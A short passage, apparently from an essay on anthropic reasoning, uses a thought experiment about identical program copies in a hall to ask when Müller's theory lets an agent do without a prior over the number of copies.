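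For the program in the hall, the theory removes one question that evidence can't settle. All the machines share the same self state and receive the same feed, so the program can predict its own future without a prior for the number of copies. If it cares only about what will happen to it, it has no reason to buy the ticket, because the accounts never affect it. But if the winnings go to a charity, they can affect other people, who on Müller's theory can share a world with the program if their self states contain enough information about that world. Those people can count the machines in the hall, and the charity's budget for helping them depends on how many machines are running. A program that cares about these people still needs a probability that the operator started a thousand machines.
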